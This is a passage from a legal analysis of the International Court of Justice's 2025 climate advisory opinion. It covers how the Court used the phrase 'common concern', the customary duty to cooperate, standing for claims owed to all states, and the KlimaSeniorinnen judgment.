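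| Paragraph | Whose words | The Court's point | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | General Assembly, resolution 43/53 | History of climate diplomacy | No change |
| 95 | General Assembly, resolution 43/53 | The questions cover a wide range of conduct | No change; the reasons come earlier |
| 115 | The Court's | States must follow the UN Charter's principles when they deal with climate change | No change; the principles bind members anyway |
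| 126 | The Court's | The ozone treaties are relevant to the climate | No change; the treaties cover some greenhouse gases |
| 155 | Paris Agreement, preamble | Fairness between generations is relevant | No change; the climate convention requires it in Article 3 |
| 285 | The Court's | States need to share technical knowledge | The Court loses one of two stated reasons |
| 308 | The Court's | Cooperation is a legal obligation | No change; the Court had already found the duty in custom |

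The Court also mentions the phrase when it discusses which states may object to a breach and recalls the preambles of the climate treaties. Grech considers this the most significant use in the opinion. It concerns who may enforce the rules rather than what they mean.

In paragraph 126, the Court describes the protection of the atmosphere from certain man-made substances as "an issue of common concern", although the ozone treaties do not call their subject a common concern. This suggests that the judges were using the words as an ordinary description of a problem that affects every state, not as a special status that states confer by treaty. Paragraph 285 gives slight support to the opposite reading. There the Court says that the need for technical cooperation reflects the scientific complexity of climate change and "its status as an issue of common concern". Of the seven mentions, this one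 comes closest to deriving something from the designation. But the Court immediately adds that the measures available to states depend on shared information, which would be a sufficient reason for such cooperation by itself.

The Court also strengthened the Paris recital a little in paragraph 155 by introducing the quotation with "because", which turns the parties' acknowledgement into a reason. It then used the recital to support intergenerational equity, the principle that present generations must leave decent conditions to later ones, and gave common concern no separate legal role.

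### Paragraph 95 and the conduct of private companies

Paragraph 95 concerns the scope of the General Assembly's questions, which participants disputed. The Court read the questions as covering every act or omission of a state that results in emissions harming the climate, whether on the production or the consumption side. In paragraph 94 it had already declined to limit them to acts that directly emit greenhouse gases. The Court based this reading on the wording of the questions and found support in the replies to a judge's question about states where companies produce fossil fuels. Most of those who replied thought that licensing and subsidising production were covered too. A state that licenses a coal mine therefore falls within the opinion even if other countries burn all the coal.

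In paragraph 95 the Court found further confirmation in the terms "climate system" and "climate change", which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines broadly. It also extended the inquiry to non-state actors within a state's jurisdiction or effective control, such as the company that runs the mine. The Court used the phrase only after making these points, when it remarked that such a broad scope was "particularly apt" for a problem of this magnitude, which the General Assembly has called the "common concern of mankind" and an "unprecedented challenge of civilizational proportions".

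The scope would be just as wide without the first of those quotations. The judges were interpreting a question and took the phrase from a resolution, so the passage is also not an example of a preamble guiding the reading of an article. Paragraph 95 settles only what the Court will examine, and does not by itself oblige a government to control private companies. The Court finds that obligation much later, in the duty of due diligence. Under paragraph 282, states must have rules that regulate both public and private operators, and must monitor and enforce them.

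Papadaki's *In a general manner* treats the phrase as part of how the Court set the scope of the questions. She argues that the broad reading moved the opinion away from the responsibility of particular groups of states and towards general statements. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf objected in a separate opinion that the Court had in effect rewritten the questions, because the General Assembly had wanted to know what follows when some states' breaches harm more vulnerable ones. If he is right, the broad reading disadvantaged the small islands, because the Court addressed the conduct of all states and so said less about the few that did most of the damage. Papadaki is more positive overall and thinks the generality has made the opinion easier for lawyers to build on.

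### Where the Court left the phrase out

The Court did not use the phrase in the passages where it would have mattered most. Paragraph 161 lists the principles that guide the interpretation of climate law: sustainable development, equity, intergenerational equity, precaution, and common but differentiated responsibilities, under which a state's obligations depend on its past emissions and its means. The Court considered and excluded the "polluter pays" principle, but it did not consider common concern, which is surprising if the concept is a structural principle of the opinion.

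The second passage is the Court's interpretation of the Paris Agreement's rule that each climate pledge "will" reflect a state's "highest possible ambition". Some participants argued that states could put whatever they liked in their pledges. The eleventh recital was ideally suited to this question, since the words were ambiguous and the recital was in the same treaty, but the Court applied Article 31 without using it. The Court read "will" as prescriptive and noted that Article 3 of the agreement expects ambitious efforts towards the agreement's purpose. Pledges must also take account of the five-yearly review of progress, and the first review had found the parties off track. The Court added that the transparency rules would be pointless if states had complete freedom. It also relied on the customary duty to prevent environmental harm. It concluded that each party must do its utmost, and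 that the pledges taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The Court was willing to rely on preambles. Some states had argued that the climate treaties displace other international law on the subject. The Court rejected this, according to the text published by the United Nations, partly because the preambles of the climate convention and the Paris Agreement refer to other rules and principles. It treated those recitals as evidence of what the parties had accepted, and it could easily have treated the recital on common concern the same way.

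Grech writes that the Court interpreted treaties and obligations through common concern. The opinion does not support this for the content of states' duties, since every duty to cut emissions, assess risks or regulate companies would still stand if the phrase were deleted. His claim is stronger for the passage on who may object to a breach, where the Court does connect the designation to a legal conclusion.

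### KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland

The best example of a court using the phrase as a reason is the European Court of Human Rights' 2024 judgment in KlimaSeniorinnen. Grech calls it "the real breakthrough", which is hard to reconcile with his statement that courts before the 2025 opinion had used the concept only implicitly or rhetorically.

KlimaSeniorinnen is an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women. The association and four of its members, all over 80, complained that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to heatwaves, which are especially dangerous for elderly women. The Swiss courts had dismissed the case without examining its substance. On 9 April 2024 the Grand Chamber held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private and family life. Switzerland had missed its earlier emissions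 target and had not set quantified limits on its future emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise. The judges also held unanimously that Switzerland had denied the association proper access to a court.

The hardest question in the case was whether anyone could bring the Article 8 complaint. Only a victim of a violation may apply to the court, and in climate cases the judges set a high threshold for individuals, who must be exposed to particularly intense effects and have a pressing need for individual protection. The four women did not meet it, so the finding under Article 8 depended entirely on the association. An association can't suffer from heat, and normally it could not complain about its members' health on their behalf. The court made an exception for climate cases, allowing an association to bring such a claim if it is lawfully established, exists to defend people against climate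 harm, and can genuinely represent them, even if none of those people would qualify as a victim alone.

The judges use the phrase as one of their grounds for this exception, whereas in the International Court of Justice's paragraph 95 it follows the conclusion. In paragraph 489 they say that people who face complex public decisions can often defend their interests only through associations. They consider this especially true of climate change, because its effects are a common concern of humankind and not of any one person or group. In paragraph 499 they list climate change's status as a common concern, and the need to share burdens fairly between generations, among the reasons for allowing associations to sue.

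The judges had also taken the phrase from a different treaty, the climate convention. The preamble to the European Convention on Human Rights, which dates from 1950, does not mention common concern, so the phrase was not part of the context under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31 also lets a court consider other relevant rules that bind the parties, but a recital in the climate convention is barely a rule. The European Court's long practice of reading its convention in the light of present-day conditions probably explains the borrowing better.

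The judges would probably have reached the same result without the phrase, though this is the one case where that is not obvious. They had other grounds in the complexity of the subject, the interests of later generations, and the Aarhus Convention of 1998, which gives environmental groups access to the courts. They could also have said in ordinary words that a harm spread over everyone leaves few people who stand out as victims. But the point was decisive, and Tim Eicke, the dissenting judge, thought the majority had gone well beyond what interpretation allows. When a new rule is that contested, one more supporting reason may well matter. The use of the phrase was doctrinal in Grech's sense, even though the ruling had much other support.

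On the same day, the Grand Chamber rejected a complaint by six young people from Portugal against their own country and 32 other states. They argued that emissions anywhere in Europe affected them, which is much the same idea as common concern. The claims against the 32 other states failed because the European Convention on Human Rights protects people within a state's "jurisdiction", and the judges refused to extend that term to everyone whom a state's emissions reach. The claim against Portugal failed because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

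## The duty to cooperate

When a court uses the phrase "common concern" to choose between two meanings of a treaty article, the legal obligation still comes from the article. Some scholars go further and argue that states must cooperate on a problem once they have called it a common concern. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice called climate change a common concern and, in the next sentence, held that states have a legal duty to cooperate on it. It is much less clear that the duty comes from the designation.

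### How the Court found the duty

The Court establishes the duty in paragraphs 140 to 142, before applying it to the climate. It starts with Article 1 of the UN Charter, which makes cooperation in solving international problems one of the UN's purposes. It then cites the 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, in which the General Assembly spelled out that commitment. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, the Court had treated states' adoption of this declaration as a sign that they accepted its contents as law. The Court also cites the climate treaties, other environmental treaties, and the declarations of the UN conferences at Stockholm in 1972 and Rio in 1992. It concludes that the duty to cooperate to protect the environment is a customary rule.

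The evidence of state practice is rather thin. In the text the United Nations published, the Court lists documents on which states had agreed and refers to "the related practice of States" without describing any. Jahn and Suchantke, in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, note that the existence and content of a customary duty to cooperate were unclear before the opinion. They also observe that the Court interprets custom partly by deduction from common interests and does not rely on state consent alone.

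The Court makes such a deduction in paragraph 141. States already have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the Court points out that uncoordinated efforts may achieve little. If one country closes its steelworks and production moves to a dirtier plant in a neighbouring country, emissions may not fall. The Court also derives the duty to cooperate from the principle that states conserve shared resources out of shared interests and in good faith. In paragraph 142, it adds that this duty can guide the interpretation of other rules.

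The Court starts from Article 1 of the Charter, which covers economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems of every kind and on its own might support a duty to cooperate on almost anything. But the Court finds a customary duty only for the environment, where it has many specific texts to rely on. This fits the cautious view of Rüdiger Wolfrum, a former president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Ahmad and Bogdanova cite him for the point that duties to cooperate are not commonplace in international law. Cottier cites him for the point that they exist only in particular fields, where states have consented to them or custom has established them. Wolfrum counted the environment among those fields. In a 2001 case about a British nuclear plant on the Irish Sea, he called cooperation the overriding principle of international environmental law. On this view, anyone who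 asserts a duty to cooperate on a new subject, such as frontier AI, has to find a treaty or show a custom.

### What the duty requires

The Court sets out the content of the duty in paragraphs 301 to 307, starting with its 2022 judgment on the Silala, a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile. In that case it said that cooperation is especially vital when states can protect a shared resource only by working together closely and continuously. It now says that this applies even more to the climate system, "a resource shared by all States". The diplomats of 1988 had avoided calling the climate a common resource, but the Court probably means only that every state depends on it, not that states own it jointly.

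Paragraph 304 is the central passage. Cooperation must be "sustained and continuous", so a single conference or a one-off grant is not enough. Treaties are a principal form of such cooperation. States need not conclude any, but they must make good-faith efforts "to arrive at appropriate forms of collective action". Good faith means roughly that a state negotiates in order to reach a result.

The Court says states are free not to conclude treaties, but then comes close to withdrawing that freedom. It says that for climate change, the duty requires states to agree on genuine forms of cooperation, such as those in the Paris Agreement. In paragraph 305 it adds that states must cooperate to achieve concrete emission targets or a method for working out each state's contribution. But agreement depends on other governments, so a state can't be at fault merely because the talks fail. The duty makes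 better sense as a duty to try, and in paragraph 218 the Court does call it an obligation of conduct, measured by due diligence.

States may choose how they cooperate. One might share satellite data while another pays for sea walls. According to paragraph 306, this discretion does not excuse a state from cooperating with due diligence, or allow it to present its effort as "an entirely voluntary contribution" that nobody may scrutinise. Money and technology alone do not satisfy the duty. States must also keep developing and carrying out a collective climate policy that shares the burdens fairly. The duty is heavier for states with greater responsibility and means.

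Paragraph 307 deals with treaties that have become too weak. The climate treaties do not address whether the worsening crisis makes further treaty obligations necessary, so the Court turns to customary law. It uses the duties to cooperate and to prevent harm as the standard for judging whether the existing treaties still serve their purpose and whether states must go further. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion*, concludes that states may fall short of the duty to cooperate even if they carry out every existing climate treaty. For example, if a state had met its own pledge in full but the world was still heading for 2.5°C of warming, the state would still have to take part in looking for a better arrangement.

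### Paragraph 308

The passage on cooperation ends with the two sentences of paragraph 308. The Court first says "Climate change is a common concern." It then calls cooperation "a pressing need and a legal obligation". There is no "therefore" between the sentences, so the reader has to decide how they are connected.

In *The ICJ Gives 'Common Concern' Principle Legal Teeth*, Uhm (2025), a professor of international law, writes that the Court affirmed common concern as a legal principle and tied it directly to the duty to cooperate. On this reading, declaring something a common concern is the legal basis for the duty, so states would also have to cooperate on biodiversity and any other problem they describe this way.

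The idea is much older than the opinion. Ahmad and Bogdanova list several scholars who derive a duty to cooperate from the designation. They include Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme at the time of the 1990 meeting in Malta, and Antônio Cançado Trindade, who later became a judge on the International Court of Justice. Another is Shinya Murase, who led the International Law Commission's work on the atmosphere. Jahn and Suchantke report that he called common concern, prevention and cooperation a "trinity". Cottier, who builds a wider set of duties on the concept, holds that recognising a common concern automatically endorses the need for cooperation. The reasoning is that states call a problem a common concern because no state can solve it alone, so a state that accepts the description but refuses to work with others contradicts itself.

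The step from a need to cooperate to a duty to cooperate is weak, because governments often agree that they need to do something without accepting an obligation to do it. The Court did not take this step when it looked for the reason behind the duties to cooperate in the climate convention. In paragraph 216 it found that reason in the preamble's recital that the global nature of climate change calls for the widest possible cooperation, and it did not mention the recital on common concern.

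On the other reading, the duty was already customary and the phrase only describes the problem. The Court's text supports this reading better. The words "common concern" do not appear in paragraphs 140 to 142, where the Court establishes the duty, and several of its sources (the Charter, the 1970 declaration and the Stockholm declaration) predate Malta's proposal of 1988. The duty also applies to problems that no one has declared a common concern of humankind, such as pollution in a lake that two states share.

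The designation could still be an additional source of the duty, but the Court did not need one. Jahn and Suchantke argue that the Court uses common concern to support duties that rest on other grounds. They misquote paragraph 308 as saying "common concern of humankind", but their position is still plausible because the "shared interests" of paragraph 141 are close to the same idea. Common concern helps to explain why cooperation matters so much for the climate, and a court could cite it to justify a stricter standard, but it would be hard to show that the duty depends on it.

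### A state that blocks every text

An oil-exporting state could belong to all the climate treaties, send a large delegation to every annual conference and file its reports on time, yet object to every draft that mentions fossil fuels. The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules and decide by consensus, so a determined objector can usually keep a sentence out of the final text. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reported from the November 2026 conference in Antalya that some participants were resisting any language that would curb the use of fossil fuels.

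The state has a reasonable defence. It need not conclude treaties, it may choose its means, and it can argue that the drafts put an unfair burden on countries that depend on oil. The Court made a fair sharing of burdens part of the duty. The Court does not mention obstruction in paragraphs 301 to 308, so a complainant would have to rely on the requirement of good faith and on older decisions about negotiation.

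In the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957, the tribunal held that France did not need Spain's consent to divert water that flowed towards Spain, as long as France returned the water. But the tribunal added that a state may violate good faith by breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice said that negotiations are not meaningful when a party insists on its own position without considering any change to it.

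By these standards, a single veto is not a breach, and neither are ten if the state explains them and offers other wording. Rejecting every draft for a decade without proposing an alternative looks much more like a breach, and attending every meeting would not be a defence. In paragraph 208, the Court says that a state does not discharge its duty to adopt climate policies by adopting one "as a mere formality", and the same reasoning should apply to attending meetings.

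Even so, the case would be hard to prove. The older decisions concerned two or three states with a defined dispute, whereas nearly 200 governments take part in a climate conference. Much of the bargaining happens in private, and several delegations often object to the same line, so each can say the text would have failed anyway. A leaked instruction to prevent any outcome would be very strong evidence, but complainants can't count on finding one.

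### A state outside the treaties

The customary duty to cooperate also binds states that are not parties to the climate treaties. The treaties still matter to these states because the Court uses treaty practice to determine what custom requires. According to paragraph 314, full compliance with the climate treaties in good faith "suggests" that a state substantially complies with custom too. This is only an indication, since the two sets of obligations are independent and do not necessarily overlap.

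Under paragraph 315, a non-party may in certain instances meet its obligations under customary law by cooperating with the parties in a way equivalent to membership. If it does not cooperate in this way, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies and practices conform to custom. A non-party could rely on its record if it publishes its emissions, sets itself a serious target, sends observers to the conferences and pays for adaptation abroad. One that expands its coal mines, publishes nothing and stays away would have to explain how else it meets the duty.

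Foster wonders whether the Court was signalling that it would reverse the usual burden of proof. Normally a state that alleges a fact has to prove it, and in Pulp Mills (2010) the Court held that the precautionary approach did not reverse that rule. It would be surprising for the Court to make so large a change in one sentence of an advisory opinion. More likely, the non-party only loses the benefit of paragraph 314. A complainant would still have to establish the facts about the coal mines and the non-party's absence, and the non-party would then have to justify its conduct.

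### The United States

The United States is now the main test of these paragraphs. It has emitted nearly a quarter of the carbon dioxide released since 1850, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), and only China emits more greenhouse gas today.

The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the depositary notice. The United States is still a party to the climate convention (UNFCCC). The United Nations recorded its notice of withdrawal from the convention on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg (2026), in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*, call it a legal grey area whether a president can withdraw unilaterally from a treaty that the Senate approved. That is a question of US law, however, and the UN has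 circulated the notice in the usual way.

The United States must perform its duties under the convention until February 2027, and withdrawal does not end its responsibility for earlier breaches. Freedman and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the administration had skipped its annual emissions inventory. The Court classes the duty to produce and publish inventories as an obligation of result, so a complainant would have to show only that the inventory is missing.

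A state may lawfully leave either treaty on a year's notice. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it keeps any duty it also has under other rules, and Foster makes the same point about the United States' duties under customary law. Customary law requires the United States to make a diligent effort to prevent harm and to cooperate, though it does not require the country to meet the Biden administration's pledge under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 61–66% by 2035.

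The US federal government shows little sign of either. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that the United States sent no delegation to the annual conference for the second year running, is no longer trying to reduce its emissions and has halted funding to help vulnerable countries cope. According to AP, the country is also leaving the UN's climate science panel and the Green Climate Fund, which helps poor countries. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the United States seeks cooperation "where it serves our people". This is very close to treating cooperation as a matter of choice, which the Court says it is not.

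Such conduct is not equivalent to that of a treaty party, so under paragraph 315 the United States would have to show in some other way that it complies with custom. Its best evidence would probably come from below the federal government. Volcovici describes governors and members of Congress filling the venues in Antalya. In international law, California's conduct counts as that of the United States, so its climate measures would help show an effort to prevent harm. They would be weaker evidence of cooperation, because a governor can't negotiate for the country or commit federal money. On the reported facts, the United States would probably fail to show that it complies.

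The Democrats in Antalya promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement. Rejoining takes effect thirty days after a government files the papers, but only parties to the climate convention can join the agreement. Once the US withdrawal from the convention takes effect in February 2027, a future president would have to rejoin both.

### Proving a breach

A state breaches the duty if it fails to use the means available to it, in good faith, to work towards collective action. According to paragraph 299, due diligence sometimes requires states to notify and consult each other, particularly when an activity, such as a change of policy on extracting fossil fuels, significantly affects the collective effort. Missed procedural steps like these are the easiest failure to prove, because it is fairly simple to establish whether, for example, a government consulted other states before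 it opened a large oil region.

Argentina won its procedural claim in Pulp Mills. Uruguay had authorised mills on a shared river without first informing the joint river commission, and had allowed construction before the negotiation period ended. Argentina failed to prove that the mills polluted the river unlawfully. Its procedural claim relied on a treaty that set out the steps and deadlines, whereas customary law has no such timetable for the climate.

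The quality of a state's cooperation is harder to judge because nobody has fixed each state's fair share. A post on Verfassungsblog, a website on public law, argues that the Court bases the duty on differentiated obligations but does not specify how to quantify them. It attributes this to the Court's reluctance to decide questions of distribution, which helps preserve its legitimacy.

A state's fair share of emissions cuts can vary greatly with the measure used. Suppose the world has to cut its annual emissions by 10 billion tonnes, and a rich state has 4% of the world's population, 12% of current emissions and 24% of historical emissions. Its share of the cut is 0.4 billion tonnes by population, 1.2 billion by current emissions and 2.4 billion by historical emissions. An offer to cut 1 billion tonnes is more than double its share by population but less than half its share by historical emissions.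 A court could not call the offer too low without choosing a measure, and states have tried and failed to agree on one since 1992.

It is much easier to prove that a state refused to cooperate than that it cooperated too little. A state that stays away from negotiations is therefore easier to fault than one that attends and obstructs them, although the obstructing state may well do more damage.

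## Which states may bring a claim, and for what

Proving that a state has refused to cooperate, or has let its emissions grow unchecked, achieves little if no one has standing, the right to bring a claim. International law traditionally gave standing only to the state that the breach had wronged. That rule works for a seized ship or a polluted river, where the victim is fairly obvious, but works badly for harm spread across the whole world. Some lawyers argue that once states call a problem a common concern, any of them may bring a claim.

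### From duties between two states to duties owed to all

Most international duties are owed by one state to another, even under a treaty with many parties. Nearly every state has joined the convention that protects diplomats, but a government that arrests the Brazilian ambassador breaches a duty it owes to Brazil, so a third state such as Peru has no claim.

In 1966 the International Court of Justice rejected claims by Ethiopia and Liberia against South Africa over its rule of South West Africa, now Namibia, where it had imposed apartheid. The Court held that neither claimant had a legal right or interest of its own in how South Africa treated the territory's people. It added that an actio popularis, a claim that any member of a community may bring in the public interest, "is not known to international law as it stands at present".

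The Court changed direction four years later in Barcelona Traction. Belgium had sued Spain over Belgian shareholders' losses in a Canadian company, and the Court dismissed the case because only Canada could claim for the company. But the judges also remarked that a state owes some duties "towards the international community as a whole", and that every state has a legal interest in their protection. Their examples were the bans on aggression and genocide and the protection of people from slavery and racial discrimination. Lawyers call these duties obligations erga omnes, which means "towards all". The Court did not need the remark to decide the case, and for a long time it had little practical effect. Papadaki quotes the lawyer Hugh Thirlway, who wrote in 1990 that such obligations might be an "empty gesture" with no practical interest outside genocide.

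The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing international law, turned the idea into rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. These are not a treaty, but the Court treats much of their content as customary law. Under Article 42, a state counts as injured if the duty was owed to it individually. If the duty was owed to a group or to all states, a state counts as injured when the breach specially affects it or undermines the whole arrangement, as secret rearmament does under a disarmament treaty. Under Article 48, any other state may still complain if the duty was owed to the international community as a whole, or to a group that includes it and has a collective interest to protect. When the group consists of the parties to a treaty, the duty is called an obligation erga omnes partes.

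The Gambia relied on such an obligation in 2019, when it sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Gambia, a West African country, had suffered no damage from the attacks. Myanmar objected that the specially affected state was Bangladesh, where hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled. In 2022 the Court rejected the objection and held that any party to the convention, "without distinction", may invoke another party's responsibility for breaching such an obligation.

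Belgium had already won a similar point against Senegal in 2012 under the Convention against Torture, and several more cases have followed. Nearly all rest on treaties. Jackson and Paddeu (2026), in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*, count only one, Nicaragua's case against Germany, that relies partly on customary duties owed to all. They think this is probably because these treaties contain clauses giving the Court jurisdiction, and customary law does not.

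### An argument from 1990

In *Standing to Challenge Human Endeavors That Could Change the Climate*, Kirgis argued that the General Assembly had already settled the question for the climate when it called climate change a common concern in 1988. He thought this implied that states' climate duties, "whatever" they might be, were owed to all. Any state could then protest against another's climate policy without showing that it was uniquely affected, and could sue in any tribunal with jurisdiction. He did not see the 1966 judgment as an obstacle, because its subject was not one that states had expressly defined as a common concern.

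It is easier to infer standing from common concern than to infer a duty to cooperate. Standing depends on which states a breach concerns, and states that call a problem a common concern have said that it concerns all of them. But they may have meant only that every state may discuss it. A government can accept questions about its coal mines at a conference without agreeing that any state that asks them may take it to court.

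Kirgis also argued on practical grounds that by the time one country can show special harm, the damage to everyone may be too great to calculate. Wide standing lets several governments object early and share the burden. He conceded that it might encourage premature complaints. He also warned that a state that may object but stays silent can lose its right to object, so if nobody protested against a harmful policy, every state might have acquiesced in it. This danger seems small in practice, since no government can protest against every power station in the world, and courts infer consent from silence only when the circumstances call for a reaction.

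He limited his argument in two ways. Individuals would gain no standing of their own, and states outside a treaty would probably not gain a right to enforce it merely because its subject was a common concern.

### Paragraphs 439 to 443 of the 2025 opinion

Thirty-five years later the Court reached much the same conclusion by different reasoning. In paragraph 440 of the text published by the United Nations, it deals with custom and treaties separately.

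On customary law, the Court starts from all states' common interest in protecting "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". It concludes that states owe their customary duties on greenhouse gases, in particular the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, to the international community as a whole. The Court does not mention common concern here, although Kirgis had based his whole argument on the phrase.

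On treaty duties, the Court notes that the parties to the climate convention and the Paris Agreement acknowledged climate change as "a common concern of humankind" requiring a global response. It adds that these treaties are meant to protect an essential interest of all states in safeguarding the climate system. It concludes that each party owes its duties under these treaties to all the other parties.

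| | Custom | Climate treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Common interest in commons such as the atmosphere | Common concern and an essential interest of all states |
| Uses the phrase | No | Yes |
| Duties covered | Duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, especially the duty to prevent harm | "The obligations" in paragraph 440; the "main mitigation obligations" in paragraph 441 |
| Who may complain | Any state | Any party to the treaty |

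The Court's conclusion about the treaties would probably hold without the phrase "common concern". The Genocide Convention and the Convention against Torture do not call their subjects a common concern, yet the Court found that each party owes certain duties to all the others because of those treaties' purposes. The recital is good evidence of a treaty's purpose because the parties chose its words, and here the Court puts it first among its reasons.

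Calling something a "common concern of humankind" could matter more in a treaty whose purpose is less clear. A government accused of destroying its rainforest might argue that the biodiversity convention mainly coordinates national policies. A distant party could point out that the preamble calls the conservation of biological diversity a common concern. That might well give the party standing, but it would not prove a breach. The party could not easily rely on the Court's reasoning about customary law, because a forest inside one state is not a global commons. That reasoning may be hard to apply to frontier AI for the same reason.

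In paragraph 441 the Court quotes its 1970 statement in Barcelona Traction that duties owed to all are by their nature "the concern of all States". The wording is close to "common concern", which may explain why the judges thought that phrase belonged in this part of the opinion. But in 1970 the Court was describing duties it considered important enough to be owed to everyone. It did not suggest that states could give a duty this status by declaring its subject a concern.

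### Which duties are covered

Jackson and Paddeu welcome the result but find the reasoning underdeveloped. Their main doubt about the treaties concerns the wording of two adjacent paragraphs. In paragraph 440 the Court says that "the obligations" under the climate treaties are owed to all parties. In paragraph 441 it says that all parties have a legal interest in the "main mitigation obligations", the principal duties to limit emissions. The narrower phrase could be a correction of the broader one or just an example of the obligations it covers.

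If a rich country stopped paying the climate finance it owes to developing countries, any party to the Paris Agreement could object under the wide reading, but under the narrow one, perhaps only the countries that should have received the money could. It is also uncertain whether every party could object to the United States' failure to submit its emissions inventory. An inventory is part of the system for limiting emissions, but a court might not consider submitting one a main obligation.

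Jackson and Paddeu have a similar doubt about custom. The Court says that only "certain rules" on global common goods may produce duties owed to all, but it relies only on states' common interest in those goods. By definition everyone has an interest in a common good, so this can't explain why some rules qualify and others don't. In earlier cases the Court also considered how important the right was, or whether the duty could sensibly be owed between just two states. Jackson and Paddeu think the climate finding can be reconciled with those cases, because a breach that damages a common good often has no particular victim. They quote James Crawford, who led the Commission's final work on the Articles, asking "which international obligations are not in some sense established" to protect a collective interest. Without a stricter test, nearly any multilateral duty could qualify.

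The finding on duties to limit emissions is nonetheless fairly secure. It fits both the wide and the narrow readings, and if only specially affected states could enforce these duties, many breaches would have no obvious claimant.

### What injured and non-injured states may claim

Paragraph 443 gives non-injured states fewer remedies. They may ask for an end to the breach but may not claim reparation for themselves. Reparation can be restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation in money, or satisfaction (such as an apology or a court's formal declaration that the conduct was wrongful).

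| Claim | Injured state | Non-injured state |
|---|---|---|
| End a continuing breach | Yes | Yes |
| Assurances that it will not happen again | Yes, where circumstances require | Yes, where circumstances require |
| Restitution, such as rebuilding infrastructure or restoring ecosystems | For itself | Only for the injured state or other beneficiaries |
| Compensation | For itself | Only for the injured state or other beneficiaries |
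| Satisfaction | For itself | Only for the injured state or other beneficiaries |
| Proof that the breach caused damage | Needed for reparation | Needed only when it seeks reparation for others |

The right to seek reparation on someone else's behalf is newer than it may appear from the table. The Commission admitted that including it in Article 48 involved "a measure of progressive development", meaning that it was not simply recording existing law. Jackson and Paddeu note that the Court adopted the rule in 2025 without citing any practice since Article 48, and they consider this the first time it had recognised such a right. In The Gambia's case and two others that were pending when they wrote in April 2026, the claimants are seeking reparation for victims, so the Court may soon have to explain how the right works. It is still unclear who would receive and distribute the money, and whether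 a ruling would prevent the injured state from bringing its own claim later. A separate, disputed question is whether a non-injured state may also take countermeasures.

Only an injured state can recover for itself, so it matters which states count as injured. Jackson and Paddeu report that Judge Yusuf criticised the Court for not examining whether small island states, the least developed countries and others hit hard by sea level rise or extreme weather meet the test in Article 42. The Court said that specially affected states are in principle entitled to the same remedies as other injured states, but it did not identify which states are specially affected. An island state that has lost inhabited land would probably meet the test, but it must still establish this in its own case. Yusuf's criticism is therefore fair, even if the Court had good reason not to decide the facts for some forty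 countries in an advisory opinion.

### A claim against a large emitter

Suppose a landlocked European country with only modest climate damage sues a large emitter. Both are parties to the Paris Agreement. The emitter has pledged a very small cut in emissions, subsidises coal and keeps licensing new mines, although studies by its energy ministry show that much deeper cuts would be cheap.

The claimant can easily establish standing, since it does not have to show any damage to itself. It may invoke the customary duty to prevent harm as any state may, and the duties concerning the pledge as a party to the agreement. It should, however, send a detailed complaint before it sues. In 2016 the Court dismissed the Marshall Islands' cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan over nuclear disarmament because it found that no dispute had existed when the cases were filed. A dispute exists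 only if the respondent knew, or could not have been unaware, that the other state opposed its position.

The claimant also needs a court with jurisdiction. For now, this report assumes that both countries have accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes of this kind.

To prove a breach, the claimant must show more than high emissions. The Court says in paragraph 427 that the wrong is the failure to take appropriate action, which may consist of licensing exploration or subsidising fossil fuels, and not the emission of greenhouse gases in itself. It is no defence that private companies run the mines, because under paragraph 428 the claim concerns the emitter's own failure to regulate them. The claimant would rely mainly on the ministry's studies to show that the pledge fell short of the "highest possible ambition". Without such evidence, it would have to address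 the unsettled question of fair shares.

The claimant does not have to prove causation at this stage, because the Court holds that a state can be responsible for a breach "whether the act causes harm or not". The claimant can ask the judges to declare the breach and order the emitter to end it without tracing any flood or heatwave to the emitter's coal.

A state that also seeks compensation for a Pacific island must further prove that climate change contributed to the island's damage, and how much of that damage the emitter's breach caused. Some participants told the Court that the link to the emitter's breach was impossible to prove, and others that judges should presume it. The Court rejected both positions and required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", which a claimant must establish case by case. It accepted that scientists can calculate each state's contribution to global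 emissions, and that a claimant can sue one state without suing all the others.

Compensation might be much smaller than the damage. Suppose a cyclone does $400 million of damage to the island, and scientists attribute a quarter of it, $100 million, to climate change. If the emitter has produced 8% of historical emissions and the judges divide the loss in that proportion, its share is $8 million. But the emitter owes reparation only for unlawful conduct, and many of its past emissions were probably lawful. If a tenth of them resulted from breaches, the award falls to $800,000. The Court has not adopted this formula, and in exceptional cases judges may award a global sum when the exact extent of the damage is uncertain. Even so, a claimant would have to separate the effects of unlawful emissions from those of lawful ones.

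An order about future conduct would be much more valuable. In paragraph 446 the Court says a competent court could order a state with an inadequate pledge to adopt one that meets its obligations. To end the breach, the emitter might also have to revoke laws and administrative measures, possibly including the mining licences, and use all means at its disposal to reduce emissions as far as its obligations require. A non-injured state may claim all of this in its own name.

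### Courts need consent

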